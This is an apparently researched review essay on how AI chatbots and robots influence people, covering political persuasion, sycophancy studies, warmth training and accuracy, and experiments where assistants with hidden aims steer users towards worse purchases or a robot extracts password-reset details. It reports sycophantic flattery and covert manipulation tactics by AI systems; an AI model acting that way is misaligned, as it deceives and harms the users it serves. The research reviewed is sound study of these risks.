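| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | over a month | 26%, not significant |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, British issues | one month | 36% to 42% |
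| Chen and colleagues (2025), immigration | five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, British issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Lin and colleagues report that about a third of their effect lasted, which is higher than the figure in the table. They calculated their figure by testing how well each person's immediate change predicted their change a month later. This method has more statistical power, but it doesn't directly compare the randomly assigned groups. When they made that comparison, the remaining effect on candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero. The American experiment alone is therefore weak evidence of lasting change.

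The 57% also depends on the measure, which was average ratings on a five-point scale. When Chen and colleagues looked instead at the share of people who supported in-state fees, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so less than 40% of it remained.

The decline seems to slow over time. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only 1% of it would be left after five months. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain by demand characteristics, since few people would still be trying to please the researchers after so long. However, the follow-up was not preregistered, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

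All these figures measure the remaining effect of one or a few conversations. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might hear its arguments again before the effect fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues identify this as a question for future research.

### Conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also change beliefs about facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed in, then discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Most of the political effects were less durable, possibly because specific evidence can refute a factual claim, while an opinion about immigration also depends on values and on what people hear afterwards.

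Later work suggests that the arguments matter more than the AI's authority. Waldron describes a follow-up in which the conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking with a human expert. The chatbot in the first Yale experiment was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or an AI. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues extended the method to election denial and found that tailored conversations reduced it too.

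The same method can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories, according to a 2026 study of large language models by Costello and others, cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. The earlier successes may therefore show that people are open to a detailed argument when they have heard only one side of a subject, but they don't show that people will accept only what is true.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased.

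### How many votes could a chatbot move?

In the experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign first has to find willing voters. Chen and colleagues tested this with advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. One version offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

The number of votes gained is the number of voters multiplied by the share who talk to the chatbot, the effect on those who do, and the share of the effect that lasts until election day. For the next table, suppose that a state has a million voters, that a campaign's chatbot is as effective as the pro-Harris one (which raised her share of the vote by 2.1 percentage points), and that a third of the effect lasts for a month.

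| Who talks to the chatbot | Conversations | Votes gained on the day | Votes left after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, as with the Meta advertisement | 8,800 | 190 | 60 |
| One voter in five | 200,000 | 4,300 | 1,400 |
| Every voter | 1,000,000 | 21,000 | 7,100 |

If the other candidate leads by one percentage point, or 10,000 votes, the campaign needs just over 5,000 of that candidate's supporters to switch, since each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. That would require about 235,000 conversations on the day before the election, or about 700,000 a month earlier. If the campaign instead won over people who had not planned to vote for either candidate, it would need twice as many of them. An advertisement that gets 8,800 conversations could decide only an extremely close race.

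The effect per conversation could be larger for a less familiar candidate or a ballot measure. But the other side can use chatbots too, and voters hear many competing messages during a campaign. People who answer an advertisement may also be harder to persuade than paid participants. Chen and colleagues found signs of this when they compared conversations from Meta with conversations from their survey.

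Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot would keep its full effect in real life, while advertisements would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. The researchers had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate the figure for advertisements, and used the lowest answer. With the median answer of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. For both chatbots and advertisements, "persuaded" means that someone changed their view on a policy, which may not change their vote.

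Campaigns may find better ways to start conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These people have chosen to use the chatbots, so nobody has to pay to attract them. Chatbot companies usually don't instruct their models to support a candidate, but a company that did could reach far more voters than the Yale advertisements did, and do so repeatedly.

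## Does a warmer or more humanlike AI have more influence?

People tend to like a humanlike AI better and trust it slightly more, but there is little evidence that its looks or warm tone change what they decide. A human voice may add some influence. Agreement has the clearest effect. People whose AI takes their side in a quarrel end up much surer that they were right than people whose AI takes the other side. Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions, so it is weak evidence of how much an AI influences someone who has talked to it for months.

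The chatbots that changed political opinions seem to have done so mainly by making many factual claims, but a personable AI might also influence people through rapport. *Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, 2021) uses a distinction that the psychologist Herbert Kelman drew in 1958. People may accept influence because the source seems credible, or because they like and respect the source and want a relationship with it. If rapport matters, the same words should have more effect when they come from an AI with a friendly face, voice or manner.

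### A humanlike body and face

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, cover humanlike design. One of them, *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021), combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. The features had no positive effect on task performance.

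*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) found smaller effects. It combined 44 results on trust, from 4,147 people, and 25 on social presence (the feeling of being with another person), from 2,498 people. The table gives the effects as correlations. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. A range appears where some studies reported only that their result was not significant. The lower figure includes those results as zero, and the higher one leaves them out.

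| Humanlike feature | Effect on social presence | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.07 to 0.08 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Language | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Movement | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Face, including eye gaze | 0.69 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| All features | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.15 is easy to miss in everyday life. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, someone using a humanlike version of a robot will trust it more than someone using a machinelike version about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the design made no difference. The large figure for faces comes from a single study of 24 people, and Xu and colleagues think the results for movement deserve more attention. A humanlike appearance, probably the first thing people picture in a personable robot, had the weakest effects.

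These are also effects on ratings, not behaviour. Xu and colleagues excluded five papers for using behavioural measures, such as how people divided resources. Experiments that measured behaviour have mostly found that the body matters little. It had no clear effect on obedience in the file-renaming experiments, and humanlike features made little difference to how often people reversed their decisions in the simulated drone missions. Human faces and names did not make a panel of AI advisers more influential either. According to Schreuter and colleagues, Hertz and Wiese found in 2016 that an agent's human likeness did not affect conformity.

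There are exceptions. In Hertz and Wiese's 2018 experiment, people conformed more to humans than to machines on social tasks, though that could still be influence through information. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a robot with eye gaze made people feel more moral pressure and was better at getting them to donate. That result is hard to explain through information, because a robot's gaze gives people no information about whether a cause deserves their money.

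### A human voice

Schreuter and colleagues tested the effect of an assistant's voice on 163 people, who took an online general knowledge quiz with its help. After each answer the assistant commented, and people could then change their answer. The assistant never confirmed a first answer. On the question of which planet is third from the sun, for example, it said "I think the answer is incorrect" even to people who had chosen Earth. A third of participants read the prewritten comments as text, a third heard them in a synthetic voice, and a third heard them from an actor, who sometimes added an "oh" or "uhm".

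People changed 19.4% of their answers after reading text, 23.1% after hearing the synthetic voice and 30.0% after hearing the human voice. Only the difference between the human voice and text was statistically significant (p = .021). That difference was 10.6 percentage points, or about two more changed answers in 20 questions, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 20 points.

The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a human voice has more influence than text, but it doesn't show whether the voice has to sound human. Schreuter and colleagues suggest at one point that it doesn't, because the human and synthetic voices did not differ significantly in influence. However, the confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 16 points, so the human voice could have had much more influence. Schreuter and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Lee in which quiz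 players conformed more to a human-sounding voice than to a robotic one.

No group took the quiz without comments, so some people may have changed their answers just because they had a second chance. Some of the changes were also improvements. For example, the assistant pointed out that Mandarin has the most native speakers, which helped anyone who had not chosen it as the world's most widely spoken language. Neither issue affects the comparison between the three groups, because they all got the same comments, but both mean that the percentages don't measure how often the assistant misled people.

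The human voice may have done better because it built rapport, or because it held attention, since people can skip a line of text more easily than a recording that plays automatically. Participants who said they knew about AI technology changed fewer answers (p = .045), perhaps because they had less confidence in the assistant's knowledge. How much participants said they conformed in daily life made no difference.

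### The same reply in a warm or neutral tone

A friendly chatbot often differs from a neutral one in both the content and the tone of its replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They were studying sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

In one of their experiments, 804 people imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had judged the real author to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI's reply, which either took the author's side or agreed with the forum. Each reply came in two versions with the same content, one neutral and machinelike, the other warm and informal.

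The side the AI took had a large effect. People whose AI supported them rated themselves about two points higher on a seven-point scale of being "in the right", and were about a point and a half less willing to apologise or make amends. The AI's tone had no significant effect on either rating, whichever side it took.

That result does not rule out a small effect of warmth. The estimate for agreement has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. If the estimate for warmth is about as precise, the true effect of warmth is unlikely to be more than about 0.6 points, less than a third of the effect of agreement. One written message about an imaginary quarrel also gives an AI little chance to build rapport.

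A second experiment, with 801 people, used only the neutral replies and varied the supposed author. People who thought a person had written the reply trusted its author more, especially on moral qualities such as integrity, where the gap was 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 7. But the reply did not influence them significantly more. People can evidently trust a source more without following it more, so the small gains in trust from humanlike design may not increase influence.

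### What agreement does

In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Again, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends, though the effects were smaller than in the imaginary quarrels.

| Sycophantic minus critical AI, in points on a seven-point scale | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
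|---|---|---|
| Imaginary quarrel, tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imaginary quarrel, supposed author varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues also looked at messages participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although participants didn't have to send what they wrote.

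The experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from the sycophantic AI. In the live study, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). The gap therefore combines the effects of agreement and criticism, just as the gap between the opposing political chatbots combined the effects of both. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that talked to no AI would have avoided that problem.

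Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include such a group. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much money to invest in a fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after about three minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either a standard one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

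The standard chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet talking to it moved people away from their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had leaned in opposite directions, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot, and found that the conversation brought the two groups' choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect, and the gap between the groups was not significantly different from the gap without any conversation. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the standard chatbot to push the groups further apart.

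Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. Even a chatbot that mostly agrees can raise points the user had neglected, and people have probably thought of more reasons for their own leaning than against it. The standard chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a right answer. It made them more confident in their decisions by a similar amount, whether or not the task had a right answer.

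In both studies, more agreement from the chatbot pushed people towards the side they already favoured. The findings may differ on whether a typical chatbot leaves people more entrenched than no chatbot would, but Cheng and colleagues' design can't test that. The subject probably matters too, since someone who has quarrelled with a friend has more to defend than someone deciding what to do with $3. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so they left out information that might have changed the user's mind.

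An AI's agreement can therefore also influence users through the information it gives, if it mentions only what supports them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule, and compared feedback that confirmed their guesses with feedback that contradicted them. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They also describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues. In that study, standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes, but more explicitly sycophantic or critical ones sometimes did.

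### How much agreement do people want?

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the sycophantic AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and, in the live chat, said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The researchers worry that this preference gives companies little reason to reduce sycophancy.

By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. They were also slightly less likely to choose it for a later conversation, though the evidence is weak (p < .10). This choice had real consequences for a few participants, so it measures demand better than a stated intention does.

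Both results make sense if standard chatbots already agree about as much as people want. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that agreed about as often as commercial ones with a much harsher one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a standard chatbot with a much more flattering one. In both studies, people preferred the chatbot that was closer to existing ones. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) fits this explanation. Its participants rated an AI with an "objective" persona lower on respect and satisfaction than a standard AI or two sycophantic ones, and trusted it less than the standard one. But they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the standard one on respect, satisfaction or trust.

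If this is right, companies gain little by making their chatbots more sycophantic, but could lose users by making them much less so. Flattery may even reduce trust. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Sun and Wang (2026) found that people trusted an AI more when it agreed without flattering, but their attitudes to self-driving vehicles hardly changed.

### Does warmth make an AI less accurate?

Training an AI to be warm might change what it tells people, even if a warm tone does not persuade anyone by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained five language models on 1,617 conversations between people and chatbots, after having the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content.

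The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increases on the four tests were between 4.9 and 8.6. The gap grew to 11 points when the user's message included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to almost 12 when the user expressed sadness. As a check, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

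Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three models on a similar but larger set of conversations, and included a version with the original replies instead of warm ones. Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. One model's score on a mathematics test fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original replies, and to 59% after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from training on casual conversations that differ from the test questions.

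This is a good objection, but warmth may still be part of the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were also trained on casual conversations and did not get worse. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, so their training may have done damage unrelated to tone.

Some of their other results also count against warmth. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without training it, its score on a trivia test fell from 73% to 62%. In another experiment, they trained three models on material that matched the tests. A warm tone throughout lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, and each model scored higher when the tone varied with the subject.

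The loss seems avoidable. GPT-4o-mini got its best trivia score when it was instructed to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. The effect also depends on the model. Another model's score on the mathematics test rose from 39% to 65% when it was instructed to be warm throughout.

Both papers tested models, not the models' effects on people. The results still matter for influence because people are poor at noticing a chatbot's errors. A warm chatbot that makes more mistakes could mislead more people than a neutral one, even if people are no more likely to believe it.

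### A continuing relationship

Rapport normally takes time to develop, and few experiments last long enough for that. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites one of the longer ones, a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues. They had 981 people use a chatbot every day, either by text or with a neutral or more expressive voice. People who spent more time with it tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The researchers measured loneliness, dependence and contact with other people, but did not test whether the chatbot became better at changing people's minds.

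In shorter experiments, Zonca and colleagues' robot may have gained influence by greeting people beforehand, and Sasaki and Inaba's AI companion may have gained it by chatting with them, but neither result is conclusive.

Memory is another part of a relationship, and an AI that remembers its user can refer to their circumstances and past conversations. The British political experiments tested one benefit of this by giving chatbots personal information about participants, which added less than one point to the effect. A few facts in a prompt differ from a shared history, though, and someone may take advice more seriously from an AI that remembers how last month's job interview went, even if the advice is no better.

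General experience with AI doesn't seem to make people easier to sway towards what they already think. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did (p = .02), and they found the conversations more useful and enjoyable. But they had not built up a relationship with the chatbot in the experiment, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

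### Rapport or information?

Cheng and colleagues' experiment with warm and neutral replies comes closest to testing both explanations in one design, and its results favour the information explanation. The content of the AI's replies had a large effect, while their tone had no measurable effect. In the second experiment, the adviser's agreement also had a stronger effect on people who thought it was objective, as one would expect if they treated its verdict as evidence about who was right. People who merely enjoyed the support would have had less reason to care whether the adviser was objective.

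However, the design varied whose side the AI took, not how much information it gave. A person who reads "you did nothing wrong" gets a verdict and emotional support at the same time. Xu and colleagues describe another experiment, by Hoffman and colleagues, that varied both warmth and competence but measured only ratings. In their account, warm language made a Pepper robot more likeable and made up for the bad impression left by its errors. If that extends to behaviour, rapport could matter most after an AI has made a mistake, by keeping people from abandoning it.

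A direct test would vary warmth and information separately, and would last long enough for rapport to develop. For a month, researchers could give people a chatbot that is either warm and remembers them, or neutral and starts afresh each day. The chatbot would then argue for a policy, using either two factual claims or 20. A control group would get the same arguments from an unfamiliar chatbot. If rapport matters, the warm chatbot should persuade people better than the unfamiliar one even when both make only two claims.

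Such an experiment is more urgent because the personal agents now in wide use differ from the tested systems. Schreuter and colleagues' assistant played recordings, and Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations lasted at most four minutes. A personal agent can remember its user for months, start conversations itself, and send messages or buy things through the user's accounts. It can also influence a purchase without changing the user's mind, by selecting which three products to show.

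A long relationship also gives people a track record to judge by. Someone who follows an agent's advice after six months may be attached to the agent, or may have noticed that its advice is usually good. Researchers could separate these motives by changing the agent's name, voice and manner, keeping its memory and abilities, and telling users what had changed and what had not. People who relied on its track record should still follow its advice, while those who were attached to its personality should follow it less.

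## Can AI steer people into choices that harm them, and what protects them?

An AI with a hidden aim can steer people towards options that are bad for them, at least when the choices are hypothetical. In one experiment, people who asked a neutral assistant about a purchase favoured the best product 48% of the time, compared with 15% for people whose assistant was secretly promoting a worse one. Researchers know less about how much real money people would lose this way, because letting them lose it would be unethical. Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to protect them very little. Warning them that it is biased makes it less persuasive, but they then also resist it when it is right.

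### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion has an open aim and gives people facts and reasons to weigh. Manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. The distinction depends on the method, so a chatbot can manipulate someone into a good choice or rationally persuade them into a bad one.

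Researchers know when a chatbot has a hidden aim because they write its instructions, and fact-checkers can test its claims. Other signs of manipulation, such as pressure and emotional exploitation, are harder to measure because someone has to judge the wording. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning others, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

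They used an AI judge to find these tactics in the chatbot's replies. The judge classified 95% of clear examples correctly, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. On a small sample from the harder set, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and agreed with lay raters no more than chance. So blatant manipulation can be measured, but people do not yet agree on what counts as manipulation in less obvious cases.

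Suppose a chatbot's owner has secretly told it to promote one of two investment funds. When a customer asks which to choose, the chatbot gives three accurate reasons for that fund and never mentions that the other has lower fees. This is a borderline case of manipulation. The customer can weigh each reason, and the chatbot uses none of the eight tactics. But the customer thinks the chatbot is trying to help, so has no reason to ask what it left out. A human salesperson could say the same things without manipulating anyone, because customers know that salespeople want to sell. One practical test is whether the advice would still persuade the customer if they knew the chatbot had been told to promote the fund.

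### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an assistant based on GPT-4o. Half considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision came with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably did not exist and one with a low price but high subscription fees. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

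One version of the assistant was neutral. Another had a hidden aim and earned 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. The second and fourth rows of the table combine people who kept the best option as their favourite with those who switched to it.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
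|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: favoured the best option at the end | 48.3% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: favoured the best option at the end | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

The rows about the best option are the better measure, because Sabour and colleagues also counted a move from one harmful option to another as harm. Their abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (62.3% with the hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral assistant), but the gap is large either way. The researchers treated each person's three choices as independent, but the gaps in harmful moves would be too large to be due to chance even if each person counted only once.

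Part of the gap exists because the neutral assistant helped people. It raised the average rating of the best option by 1.0 point for both purchases and emotional problems. The assistant with only a hidden aim lowered that rating by 0.6 for purchases and by less than 0.2 for emotional problems. The manipulative assistants were better at promoting their target than at lowering the best option's rating. The one with only a hidden aim raised the target's rating by about 1.5 points in both kinds of problem.

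Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, since the list of tactics added little. This goes slightly too far, because the assistant without the list still knew each participant's personality traits and was told to consider the weaknesses associated with them. It may have used similar tactics anyway. The researchers report tactics only for the assistant with the list, which mostly tried to make the option it was promoting seem pleasant. That assistant fabricated information in less than 4% of its replies, so a fact-checker would have missed most of what it did.

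Most participants did not seem to notice the assistant's hidden aim. In decisions about purchases, when the assistant had only a hidden aim, 87% of participants called it helpful and 13% mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked. When the assistant also had the list of tactics, 29% mentioned one. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people expect an advertiser to want their money but think an assistant is on their side.

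Participants made all these choices for an imaginary customer with a set budget, and nobody bought anything. Someone spending their own money might check the reviews, or might trust the assistant just as much.

### A robot that asks for secrets and proposes a bet

Con artists often gain a person's trust and then exploit it. Security researchers call this social engineering when the aim is to get information, money or access. *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an iCub robot could use social engineering on people. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives the details.

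Each of the 61 participants met the robot alone in a room furnished like a playground. The robot began with small talk and asked for details such as their birth date, their pet's name, their boss's name and their Facebook username. Most of the questions resembled the ones websites use to reset passwords, and 92% of participants answered all of them. The robot then helped them look for five hidden eggs, and they could win €7.50 by finding them all within 20 minutes. Its hints were always correct, and people searched where it pointed at least 93% of the time.

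The robot then made an unexpected offer to the 37 people who had found all five eggs. If they found a sixth, it would double their prize, but if they failed, they would lose everything. It added, "I think you should give it a try!" and all 37 accepted.

Chance is unlikely to explain this result, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate goes down only to 91%. But nobody received the same offer from a person or a screen, so the experiment can't show that the robot made the difference. The robot's words also appeared on a television, and people accepted on average about a second before it finished speaking, so its final encouragement can't have influenced those who had already accepted. Still, 62% of those who gambled said afterwards that the robot had influenced them.

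A follow-up makes trust in the robot a less likely explanation. In *Expectations Vs. Reality*, Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues (2021) repeated the treasure hunt with 68 people and a robot that had deliberate hardware faults. According to Pasquali (2022), in *Social Engineering Defense Solutions Through Human-Robot Interaction*, everyone who reached the gamble again accepted it, whatever faults the robot had shown. People may have accepted because they wanted to keep playing.

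It is also unclear whether the gamble was a bad one. Of the 37 people, 16 found the sixth egg, so gambling was worth an average of 16/37 × €15, or about €6.50, compared with the €7.50 they already had. But with so few people, the true chance of winning could have been above the 50% needed to break even. Participants believed their prize was at stake, but the researchers later paid everyone €15.

The robot's personal questions, which followed the script of a social engineering attack, are a more realistic threat. But participants had signed a consent form that promised confidentiality, and they said they would have told a person the same things. Five of them said they were more open with the robot because a machine has no ulterior motives.

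### Do more manipulative tactics have more effect?

How often an AI uses manipulative tactics may not predict how much it changes people's choices. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. They then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds or read six cards that also favoured one side.

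The chatbot always had a hidden aim. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or make anything up, similar to the borderline case above. Afterwards, participants could give up part of a bonus of a few dollars to support a campaign group, invest bonus money in their chosen strategy, or pay for a trial of a supplement. They chose as if real money were at stake, but none was. They learned only at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. The percentages below come from the published counts, and "switched sides" covers only people who initially disagreed with the side being promoted.

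| | One-sided cards | Hidden aim, told not to deceive | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Funds: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Funds: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplements: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements: gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot changed people's opinions more than their spending. Its effect on spending was statistically significant only for the funds, where about 9 percentage points more people invested after talking to the chatbot than after reading the cards. This does not show that they acted against their interests. In the American and British versions, people who invested their $1 or £1 bonus doubled it if the strategy grew by more than 5% and lost half of it if the strategy fell by more than 5%. Investing would lose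 money on average only if a fall that large was more than twice as likely as a rise that large. The researchers also chose at random which fund the chatbot promoted, so switching funds was not a sign of harm.

Comparing the two chatbots with each other shows more about manipulation than comparing either with the cards. In the policy conversations, the chatbot told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, and the one told not to deceive used them in 8.8%. Yet the two had almost the same effect. The share of people who switched sides differed by about 4 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10), and the share who gave up money was the same.

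Both chatbots in this comparison used manipulative tactics, but the one instructed to manipulate used them more often. If tactics were spread independently across replies, at least one would appear in 84% of five-reply conversations with that chatbot and 37% of those with the other. A chatbot that used no tactics might have been less persuasive than either.

The instruction to manipulate had some effect in the other subjects. It increased the share of people who switched supplements by 14 percentage points and made people more likely to commit further to a fund they already preferred (49% against 42%). Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics in human conversations only for the policy topics, so it is unclear which tactics were responsible.

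Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned others or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The chatbot may also have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

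Counting a model's tactics before release costs companies much less than recruiting thousands of people to test it, but a low count would not show that the model has little influence. Tests in one country may not be enough either, since results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Telling people that it is an AI, or that it is biased

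Disclosing that the speaker is an AI has mostly failed to reduce its influence. In the Yale experiment on college fees, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or an AI, and AI-written advice to cheat at dice worked about as well when people knew an AI had written it. Such disclosure doesn't include whose interests the AI serves.

A warning about bias does more to reduce persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed the belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. Those given the stronger version of this warning also saw a picture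 of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Both worked significantly better than a message that said AI models can have biases and their developers try to correct them, but didn't name a side. Without a warning, 34% of people completely gave up the mistaken belief, compared with 22% with the stronger warning.

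Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so it seems to have made them resist actively rather than lose interest. But the chatbot had instructions to be truthful and to argue for the economists' view, so the warning reduced the effect of a correction. The warning itself was also questionable, because Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned towards Republican sources and Republicans read the opposite. A politician could use the same method to stop supporters from listening to an accurate chatbot.

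Even the stronger warning left almost three-quarters of the persuasion in place. The warning may work differently when the chatbot is trying to mislead people, since a more argumentative user might expose weak claims, but DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test that.

### A second voice

A second adviser could protect people by objecting when they make a decision. Pasquali tested this with a Furhat robot that narrated an interactive story. Characters in the story made offers, some of which used social engineering to get the player's virtual money or credentials. After each decision about a risky or deceptive offer, the robot argued for the opposite choice, and the player decided again.

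Among people who played remotely, the robot's objection led players to refuse about 65% of the deceptive offers they had initially accepted, but also to accept about 47% of those they had initially refused. Players had initially accepted only 32% of these offers, so the robot had many more good decisions to reverse than bad ones. These averages imply that acceptance rose to about 44%.

The robot failed as protection because it objected to good decisions as well as bad ones. If it had spoken only after a player accepted a deceptive offer, acceptance would, by the same averages, have fallen to under 12%. These results are preliminary because only eight people played in the same room as the robot, and no group decided a second time without hearing an objection.

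To give useful warnings, a robot would need to detect deceptive offers. In an earlier version of the game, Pasquali trained software to recognise them from players' reactions, including their pupils, gaze and skin conductance. It scored 79% on a measure that combines missed deceptions and false alarms, where 100% is perfect. But those players expected tricks, and a person who has noticed nothing wrong may not react the same way.

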